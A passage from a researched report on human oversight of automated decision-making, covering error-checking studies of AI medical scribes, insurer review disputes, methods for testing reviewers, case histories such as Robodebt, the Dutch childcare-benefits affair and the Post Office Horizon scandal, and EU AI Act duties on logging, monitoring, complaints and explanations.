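| Checker and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
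| Harsher model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Fox and colleagues do not claim that any of these is the true rate. If a hospital reports that its clinicians correct 30% of notes, they could be catching nearly all the failures by the strict standard or less than a third by the lenient one.

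A physician on the research team also checked 21 findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them to be real errors. Either the strict standard excluded many real errors or, as the paper acknowledges, clinicians tend to agree when asked to confirm a suspected error.

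The study measured errors in the scribes' notes. It did not measure how many of those errors clinicians would have missed when signing, because no clinician signed these notes while treating a patient. It also did not measure how often notes written by doctors contain similar errors. The lead author works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, although none of the three scribes is the researchers' own product.

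### Health insurers accused of cursory review

Two disputes in the United States concern whether insurers' staff had a real opportunity to disagree with software. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the insurer Cigna based on internal documents. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared treatments with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. It passed mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. According to the documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to open each patient's file.

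Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. But a patient may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a proposed class action against Cigna and allowed other parts to continue.

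UnitedHealth allegedly pressured staff to agree with a program's predictions. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the program, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If the target applied to the total for all patients, and the predictions for 100 patients added up to 2,000 days, staff could add only 20 days, enough for four patients to stay five days longer. Staff with such a target would rarely depart from the predictions, even if the predictions were poor.

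UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says the prediction is a guide for planning care and that decisions follow Medicare's rules. The plaintiffs suing it claim an error rate above 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not an error rate for all denials. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

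### Planting errors and known correct cases

An organisation can test its reviewers by giving them files whose correct answers it already knows. The rent-support agency could copy old applications, change the recorded weekly income, and mix the copies with ordinary work, making sure that the test doesn't trigger letters to real applicants. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. One test of this size can expose very poor reviewing but can't reliably show which of two fairly good reviewers is better.

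The test should also include correct files. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by overriding everything, much as the two clinicians in the scribe study upheld almost every item they saw. The errors should favour applicants in some files and harm them in others, since staff may be better at catching one kind. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a similar design in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI. The agency could vary the label in the same way to find out whether its staff are more lenient with software than with colleagues.

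The results make the override rate easier to interpret. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

e = (override rate − f)/(d − f).

Suppose the tests show that staff override half of the wrong refusals (d = 0.5) and 1% of the correct ones (f = 0.01). An override rate of 2.885% implies that e is 0.01885/0.49, or about 3.85%, which is 48 of 1,248 refusals. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If 48 refusals are wrong, but staff catch only a quarter of these and half of the planted errors, the override rate will be lower and the estimate will be about 24.

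### Blind review, time and agreement

In a blind second review, another person judges the file from the original evidence without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the agency sends all 72 refusals of applicants paid fortnightly to each of two groups of reviewers. One group sees the refusal first and approves 24 people, while the other sees only the application and payslip and approves 48. If the groups are equally skilled, seeing the system's answer caused reviewers to miss 24 errors.

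Another method is to record each reviewer's judgement before she sees the system's output, then check whether she changes her mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, explains that researchers can measure automation bias by counting the correct judgements people abandon after seeing wrong advice. The agency should also count the wrong judgements that reviewers fix after seeing correct advice. If reviewers abandon 10 correct answers but fix 20 wrong ones, the system improves their decisions overall, but the 10 people affected by the new errors need protection.

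Time per case is easier to collect because the audit log may already contain it. A very short time can prove that nobody read the file, but a long time doesn't prove that someone did, since the reviewer may have left it open while doing something else. The agency could also log whether the reviewer opened the payslip before accepting an income-based refusal. If she opened it in only 5% of these cases, she could not have checked the wage and pay frequency against it in the other 95%.

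Agreement between reviewers can be misleading if almost every case has the same answer. The two AI models in the scribe study agreed on 86.2% of candidates, but because both rejected most of them, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

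For the two models, this is about 0.44, which is only moderate. Even perfect agreement would not show that reviewers are right, since two caseworkers who both trust the recorded weekly income will miss the same 48 errors. Low agreement may come from unclear rules as well as careless reading. Fox and colleagues cite research in which ten clinicians often disagreed about whether suspected errors in medical notes were real. When reviewers disagree in this way, the organisation should clarify what counts as an error before blaming them for missing one.

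## Why did complaints, appeals and logs fail to stop known failures?

In some of the worst failures of automated decision-making, somebody already knew about the error, so better reviewers would not have prevented them. In the five cases below, people complained, tribunals reversed decisions or engineers logged faults. Four of the organisations carried on for months or years anyway, and the fifth stopped within weeks of the first press reports. Only the Dutch tax administration used machine learning, and even there a fixed rule caused much of the harm.

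### Australia's Robodebt scheme

"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments from people suspected of under-reporting their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took a person's annual wages from tax records and divided them equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the wages she had reported for a fortnight, the system inferred that she had under-reported. Unless she sent evidence that disproved this inference, the department demanded repayment.

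Suppose someone earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13,000, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no wages for those 13 fortnights. Her earnings average 500 a fortnight over the whole year, so the system counts 6,500 as concealed income. The scheme used no machine learning; the royal commission that investigated it described a rigid set of business rules, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

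An annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money, so Human Services needed payslips to work that out. It left recipients to find the payslips, sometimes for wages from as far back as 2010.

The earliest warning came in 2014, when lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not comply with social security law. The department told Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law needed to change, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee that March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

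People who disputed their debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. In the Department of Social Services' parliamentary transcript *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister dates the tribunal's doubts about averaging to 2016. In 2017, one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method in five cases, but the department continued averaging. The royal commission, quoted in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, explained that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" because rulings at this level were private. They would have become public only if the government had appealed to the next level, which it never did.

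An appellant could therefore win without helping anyone else who had the same kind of debt. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that, at a hearing in January 2023, the manager of the appeals branch admitted she had not read a key ruling from 2017. She said that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year, or about 33 for each of the branch's 400 staff, and that the branch could not read them all. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have recorded whether each disputed debt depended on an average and how often the tribunal reversed such debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or exchanging information about them.

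By the end of 2016, the averaging had attracted public criticism. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it ran, and the Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it was lawful, and the scheme resumed.

That conclusion depended partly on false information. The royal commission found that the Ombudsman had received the 2014 advice with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. Officials had also withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people referred to it by the royal commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and that another had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the 2015 proposal was being prepared. It cleared the other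 four of corrupt conduct. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and considered the admissible evidence too weak to prove a criminal offence.

In September 2019, the government's solicitor-general advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government then stopped raising debts on the basis of averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had collected. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims. A Federal Court judge concluded in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

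Some Australian agencies still make little use of tribunal decisions. The Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024 and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal results, particularly from cases that settled before a ruling. In August that year, a tribunal decision cast doubt on another method of calculating welfare debts. Two months later, Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's.

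### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In Australia, people won appeals, but the department ignored the reasons for those decisions. Parents in the Netherlands often lost their appeals, so there was no high success rate to alert anyone to the problem.

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare allowance in advance and may check later whether the parent was entitled to it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes the "all or nothing" rule that the tax administration applied when it found an error. If a parent had not paid all of her own contribution, or a signature was missing, she could have to repay the allowance for the whole year.

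Suppose childcare costs 10,000 a year and the allowance covers 9,000. The parent should pay the other 1,000 but pays only 900. Since 99% of the cost has been paid, officials applying a proportionate rule would reclaim 1% of the allowance, or 90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they reclaim all 9,000. Parents on low incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused to adjust the repayments to what the parent could afford.

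Machine learning had a more limited role. A self-learning model selected suspicious applications for staff to check. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. But risk profiles were outside the parliamentary inquiry's remit. In the best-documented part of the affair, the tax administration selected families because they used the same childminding agency.

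*Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), by the National Ombudsman's investigators (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), reconstructs what happened to these families. Inspectors visited 20 childminders in November 2013, found problems in many of their records, and recommended inviting each parent to bring evidence. A later inspection of the agency's books was also inconclusive. In July 2014, the tax administration nevertheless decided to stop the allowance for about 232 families and asked for their evidence only afterwards.

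The families filed 390 objections. The tax administration's letters had not explained which documents were missing or inadequate, so parents did not know what to send. The administration answered 41% of the objections after the legal deadline, by an average of 18 months. The director of the childminding agency first complained in October 2014 but did not receive the inspection report until December 2016. A lawyer for three of the parents complained to the Ombudsman in February 2016, which led to the investigation.

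Government officials had received warnings long before this. In 2009, the State Advocate, the government's legal adviser, recommended assessing each case individually and thought partial payments were possible. But he also called the strict rule "arguable", and the tax administration chose it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the rule for years. In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which set childcare policy, warned that full repayment was a very harsh penalty for parents whose childcare provider had misled them about the rules. That December, the minister began receiving letters from and on behalf of people facing large demands.

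In late 2014, the tax administration itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. But the tax administration was part of the Ministry of Finance, officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the law, and the proposal went no further. The inquiry committee noted that senior tax officials had also planned to consult politicians about honest parents caught up in group investigations. The plan stayed on a list of actions for a long time and then disappeared from it.

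In March 2017, a senior specialist in the benefits department recommended compensating the 232 families, but the minister responsible did not hear of it. That August, the Ombudsman recommended apologies and compensation. In September, the minister told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. The Ministerie van Financiën's memo *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), on the legal consequences of apologising, also reached him that month.

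His successor, Menno Snel, at first treated the 232 families as an isolated case. He began to doubt this in March 2019, and in June he learned how weak the grounds for suspecting them had been. Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, reports that the Ombudsman asked him again to find a solution after one family went to the Council of State. In October the Council abandoned its interpretation of the law, and by Christmas the government had ended the all-or-nothing rule and compensated 280 of the 287 parents it by then counted in the case.

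In the wider affair, the tax administration labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019. A random check in 2020 found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or told the parents what it was, so some of these people may still have broken rules. But it shows that the tax administration often could not support a very serious accusation from its own records.

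The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law") reports on a second inquiry into how the childcare benefits affair could have happened. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation when the report appeared, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which applied fixed rules to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, the system sent suspects an online questionnaire and could treat a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. People who no longer checked their benefits accounts might not know they had been accused.

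Local journalists reported for about a year on people whom the state unemployment agency's system had wrongly accused, some of whom faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency promised in autumn 2015 to have employees double-check the system's findings. In April 2016, the state's auditor general found that the agency still needed to explain more clearly why it had accused people.

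These changes did not help people whom the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had already accused. In its first large review, the agency reversed 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It then reviewed about 28,000 more cases from 2013 to 2015, in which staff had reportedly played some part. The agency announced in a press release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases reviewed so far that year. If the same share of all 28,000 were wrong, about 13,300 cases would be affected.

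### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office from 1999. It used fixed rules to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch appeared to have less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In July 2025, the public inquiry into the scandal estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress.

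Subpostmasters called a helpline about shortfalls they could not explain, and many remember hearing that nobody else had the problem. Meanwhile, Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors. The High Court found in December 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that one had existed from 2000 until 2006. The Post Office had at first resisted giving the claimants the error log.

The Post Office did learn of some faults. In 2010, Fujitsu's monitoring detected one that affected about 60 branches. According to notes quoted in the High Court's judgment, staff at a meeting between the two organisations listed possible harm to court cases against subpostmasters as a risk of making the fault known. The Post Office learned of another fault only when a subpostmaster reported a shortfall, a year after the fault first appeared.

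In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not give this advice to the people it had prosecuted. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, almost eight years later.

### Child benefit and travel data

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit, which normally ends if a family is abroad for more than eight weeks. In 2025, HMRC expanded a pilot that used Home Office travel records to find families who had emigrated. If the records contained a departure but no return, HMRC could stop the payments and ask the family to prove they still lived in the UK. It stopped payments to about 23,500 claimants this way. The pilot matched data using a fixed rule and did not require machine learning.

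A missing return record did not prove that a family had emigrated. Someone from Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, leaving no UK record of their return. Others had booked flights but never travelled. In October 2025, affected families spoke to journalists at The Detail and the Guardian, and the problem soon proved to be systemic.

During the pilot, HMRC compared the travel data with payroll records, which could show that a parent was still working in the UK. It dropped this check for the larger exercise. Within weeks of the press reports, HMRC apologised, restored the check and promised to give families time to respond before it stopped payments. It has since reinstated thousands of claims. Some of the 23,500 claimants really had left the UK, so there were fewer than 23,500 errors.

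### From warning to correction

In the table, "correction" means that the organisation stopped the faulty practice or a court rejected it. Compensation usually took longer.

| Case | Source of the warning | First warning | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice; tribunal decisions | 2014; 2016 | Late 2019 | About five years; about three years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Legal advice; letters from parents | 2009; December 2013 | December 2019 | Ten years; six years |
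| MiDAS | Accused claimants, through the press | About spring 2015 | Autumn 2015 for new cases; still reviewing old ones in May 2017 | About six months; more than two years |
| Horizon | Helpline calls; supplier's error log | 2000 | December 2019 | About 19 years |
| UK child benefit | Claimants, through the press | October 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Weeks |

The dates are approximate, and earlier warnings may be missing from the public record. The delays are not entirely comparable, because a tribunal ruling against a method is a much clearer warning than a call to a helpline.

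### Isolated cases and misleading categories

The documents on Robodebt, the Dutch affair and Horizon all suggest that known failures continued because organisations settled cases one at a time. Australian officials could comply with a tribunal's ruling on one debt and keep using averages for all the others. Dutch ministers heard about families at particular childcare providers but did not ask how many parents elsewhere had the same problem. The Post Office could treat each shortfall as a problem at one branch. In the child-benefit case, by contrast, journalists quickly put the individual reports together.

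A shared set of codes might have helped Australian officials connect the tribunal's decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. But codes can conceal an error if staff choose the wrong ones. Dutch officials often presented parents' difficulties to ministers as fraud, without separating deliberate deception from administrative mistakes, so additional cases looked like evidence of more fraud. The Post Office made a similar mistake when it recorded false shortfalls as money that subpostmasters owed.

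Dutch ministers received regular figures on childcare allowance, but these covered volumes, targets and performance indicators. Officials told Snel in February 2018 that the label of malice or gross negligence could leave families on a minimum income for many years. He learned only in late 2019 that they had used it to reject about two-thirds of requests for an affordable repayment plan. A shared code for recording hardship or the reason for the label could have alerted ministers to the pattern sooner.

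### The burden of proof

In all five cases, each organisation relied on the people affected to disprove its conclusion. Robodebt recipients had to find old payslips, Dutch parents had to guess which document was missing, and UK families had to show they had not emigrated. Subpostmasters had to explain shortfalls without access to Fujitsu's error log.

Requiring people to prove that a debt is wrong also distorts monitoring. Suppose an agency sends 100 mistaken debt notices and only 30 people can prove the mistake. If the agency treats the other 70 debts as confirmed, it will record an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 100%. MiDAS had an extreme version of this problem if it counted silence as evidence of fraud.

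HMRC also asked families to disprove its conclusion, but it corrected the practice within weeks, so the burden of proof does not explain why some errors lasted longer than others. HMRC could check many of the claims against payroll records, and a version of its process already included that check. It could therefore restore a step it had skipped, whereas the Australian and Dutch governments had to abandon methods they had used for years of decisions.

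### Money and legal advice

The clearest evidence of a harmful financial target comes from the Netherlands. In 2013, the benefits department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. Managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. Admitting that many of the reclaimed payments had been correct would have made the target harder to reach. Witnesses at the parliamentary inquiry said one lesson of the affair was to avoid such targets.

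Robodebt also began as a budget measure, and the royal commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind any similar proposal. The scheme's origin shows that savings were part of its purpose, but it is weaker evidence that they caused officials to ignore the tribunal. HMRC changed course quickly on the child-benefit checks even though the UK government expected them to save £350 million over five years. In the Dutch case, fear of the cost of compensation may also have mattered. The inquiry committee concluded that compensating the first group would have been affordable, but officials worried about setting a precedent for others.

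Robodebt is the best-documented case of withheld legal advice. Cabinet approved the scheme without learning of the legal obstacle, and the Ombudsman received false information about the advice. The royal commission recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, which suggests that unfinished drafts had been too easy to set aside. The Post Office likewise kept the barrister's 2013 warning from the people it had prosecuted.

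The Dutch evidence is more mixed. The 2009 advice favoured an individual approach but allowed that the strict rule might be lawful, and the highest court then accepted the rule. Officials who followed the court had a legal defence, although that did not make the consequences reasonable. The specialist's 2017 memo is a better example of withheld advice, because parliament did not receive the full text until autumn 2020. The available accounts of MiDAS and the child-benefit suspensions contain no sign that legal advice was withheld.

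### Divided responsibility

The division between supplier and user did the most harm in the Horizon case. Fujitsu had the technical evidence, while the Post Office received the complaints and brought the prosecutions. Neither organisation told the subpostmasters what they needed to know. But the Post Office knew about some of the faults by 2010 at the latest, so the division cannot explain why it stayed silent after that.

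In Australia and the Netherlands, responsibility was split between government bodies, so this kind of failure can happen without a private supplier. Human Services ran Robodebt, while Social Services was responsible for the policy. The Dutch tax administration believed the law would have to change, but another ministry was responsible for that law. HMRC depended on the Home Office for travel data, but it could restore the payroll check without waiting for better records. Contractors helped build MiDAS, though the state agency's announcement and the press reports on the audit do not show that this delayed the correction.

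### Failures that never become public

These cases cannot show how often organisations ignore warnings, because faults that staff catch early seldom lead to an inquiry or a lawsuit. Suppose organisations correct 950 of 1,000 faults within a week and leave 50 in place for years. Investigators who study only those 50 will find ignored warnings in every case and could wrongly conclude that complaints never work.

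The same problem affects the explanations. All five organisations imposed a burden of proof on individuals, but organisations that correct their errors quickly may impose one just as often. Checking this would require records of ordinary, successful corrections, which organisations rarely publish. Allegheny County's disclosure of its own faulty risk scores is an exception.

Inquiries also have the advantage of hindsight. Robodebt investigators knew which of the tribunal's thousands of decisions to read, whereas officials in 2017 had to pick them out. That difficulty is a better excuse for the delay in recognising the pattern than for withholding the legal advice, which officials already had.

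## What do laws and standards require?

Recent rules on automated decisions impose different mixes of five duties: to keep logs, monitor the system in use, accept complaints, explain and reconsider decisions, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act includes some version of all five and applies most of them to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

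### When the EU's rules apply

The main rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the dates were moved because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

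Papers and guides written before July 2026 usually give the old date, which is still formally correct for only some articles. The amendments, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III.

| Article | Who has the duty | Trigger | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: ability to log | Provider | Supplying a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
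| 19: keeping logs | Provider | Having control of the logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 26: monitoring, oversight and keeping logs | Deployer | Using a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| 72: monitoring after sale | Provider | Supplying a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| 73: incident reports | Provider | A serious incident | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| 85: complaints | Public authority | A complaint that someone has broken the Act | 2 August 2026 |
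| 86: explanations | Deployer | A request from an affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Articles 72, 73 and 86 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The three articles therefore seem to have little or no practical effect before December 2027, although a court could read them differently. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in service on the new date, until their design changes significantly.

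The exemption for existing systems can last much longer. A private lender could keep using an old system indefinitely if its design didn't change significantly, and the provider could sell more copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. If the rent-support agency's system was already in service and the wage fault began on 2 December 2027, the agency could wrongly refuse 1,536 people (48 a month for 32 months) before the logging rules applied to it. This assumes the faulty update was too small to count as a significant design change.

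The AI Act may not cover the agency's software. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's fraud rules would probably fall outside this definition. Similarly, the new US bank guidance on models does not cover a wage conversion. UK data protection law and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, however, also cover decisions made by fixed rules. The rest of this section assumes that the rent-support system includes some machine learning, perhaps to read payslips, so that the AI Act applies.

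### Keeping logs

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping* sets out, the log has to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
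- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

The Act lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. No article requires a benefits system to log the original wage, the pay frequency or the calculated weekly income. A regulator could argue that nobody can monitor the system without these fields, but the provider would have to work out for itself that it needs to log them.

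Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider and the deployer to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the provider runs the software on its own computers, the agency using it may control few of the logs and need a contract to get the rest. Neither article requires the logs to be tamper-evident. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists tamper-evident logs among ways to check compliance, but takes the idea from an auditors' manual.

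Technical standards could supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a "harmonised" European standard, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. These standards were still in preparation when Buscemi and colleagues wrote. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. An international standard creates the same presumption only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

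### A compliant log that cannot support oversight

Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, intervene and override its output. Janssen argues that a log can meet at least part of the recording duty in Article 12 without providing evidence that such oversight was possible.

A log can settle a yes-or-no question about a particular event only if the log would look different depending on the answer. Suppose a caseworker's authority to approve applications expired on 2 June, and on 3 June she accepted the refusal of applicant 4412. A log that contains only her name, the time and her action would look the same if her authority had still been valid, so it cannot show whether anyone with the power to approve the applicant saw the case. To show that, the log would also need to record what authority the caseworker had and when it began and ended.

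Janssen reasons the same way about whether protected data left a controlled environment and whether information crossed an internal barrier. For example, one AI agent at a bank might read confidential documents about a takeover and another might message the trading desk, both with permission. A list of these actions cannot show whether the message contained information from the documents, and a hash chain would prove only that nobody had altered the list.

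This claim covers the minimum that a record needs. A record could contain all the necessary information and still be false, or its readers could be incompetent. Janssen also excludes statistical questions such as fairness. A log could therefore meet the criterion for each of the 48 wrong refusals, and nobody would notice that all 48 people were paid fortnightly unless somebody counted them.

The logic holds for any log that lacks the relevant facts, but Janssen has not shown how often real logs lack them. The planned experiment would give three groups of experts the same cases. One would get only a log of actions, another would also see how the events were connected, and the third would get the legal category of each event as well. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be wrong or trivial if the first group answered as accurately as the third.

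*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that where people and AI work together, ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 itself. Such logs omit, for instance, how people divided the work and whether anyone exercised oversight. The wording of Article 12 gives this view limited support, and Janssen's narrower claim is easier to defend, because the article states what logs are for but mostly leaves open what they must contain.

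### Monitoring the system in use

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. In the rent-support case, the provider knows when it released the update and the agency receives the complaints, so somebody would have to compare the complaints with the release date.

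The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The EU argues that this will let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisations. That is reasonable, but a voluntary template also makes it easier for a provider to leave complaints out of its plan. The Omnibus also adds deployers' duties under Article 26 to the topics that the Commission's general guidelines must cover.

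Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but not to measure how many errors these people catch. Buscemi and colleagues divide their compliance checks into "controls", which examine procedures and documents, and "tests", which measure how the system behaves. All seven of their checks on human agency and oversight are controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a caseworker can override a refusal, but not find out whether she would notice a wrong one.

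The Omnibus gives deployers a new legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may use such data only if strictly necessary and if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. The rent-support agency wouldn't need this legal basis to compare refusals by pay frequency, which is not legally sensitive data.

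The White House Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies monitoring duties in a 2024 memorandum, which it replaced in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. The newer memorandum, which Rao and colleagues cite for its continuous monitoring requirements, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight, and must stop using systems that do not comply. However, agencies document their own compliance, and their chief AI officers can waive a practice for a particular system. An agency could therefore complete its paperwork without showing that its monitoring finds errors.

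Canada's directive has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it and to monitor the results for unintended outcomes. The required safeguards depend on the impact level, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

Australia's technical standard for government AI is more specific about what monitoring involves. Its *Statement 38* requires agencies to test systems periodically after deployment, monitor logs for errors and assess whether human oversight is effective. Agencies must also monitor for unintended consequences, which "typically includes" providing ways to contest outcomes, analysing data for recurring harms and checking whether certain groups are missing from the system's users. The last check is particularly useful because people who never applied will not appear in complaints.

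### Accepting complaints

Article 85 of the AI Act allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to any correction of their case. It also does not require the deployer to set up a complaints office.

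The Omnibus gives the European AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for certain systems, including many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can use its investigative powers after receiving a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. This could help if one complaint points to a fault that affects many people. But an applicant has to suspect a breach before she can report it. New York City received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years under a similar arrangement.

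Since June 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required organisations that control personal data to make it easy for people to complain to them about how it is used. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, take appropriate steps without undue delay and tell the complainant the result. Applicant 4412 could complain that her recorded weekly income was inaccurate, since data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. The agency could then correct her income without checking anyone else's.

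The US memorandum also requires agencies to seek feedback from the people who use or are affected by high-impact systems.

### Explaining and reconsidering decisions

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

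To spot the mistake, applicant 4412 would need to see the weekly income of 800 that the system calculated, but the article does not settle whether the "main elements" include that figure. The deployer may also lack the information for a full explanation if the provider built the system on another company's model, a problem that Punzi and colleagues found in recruitment. The Act requires the supplier of such a model to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider, and the Omnibus adds fines for suppliers that fail to do so.

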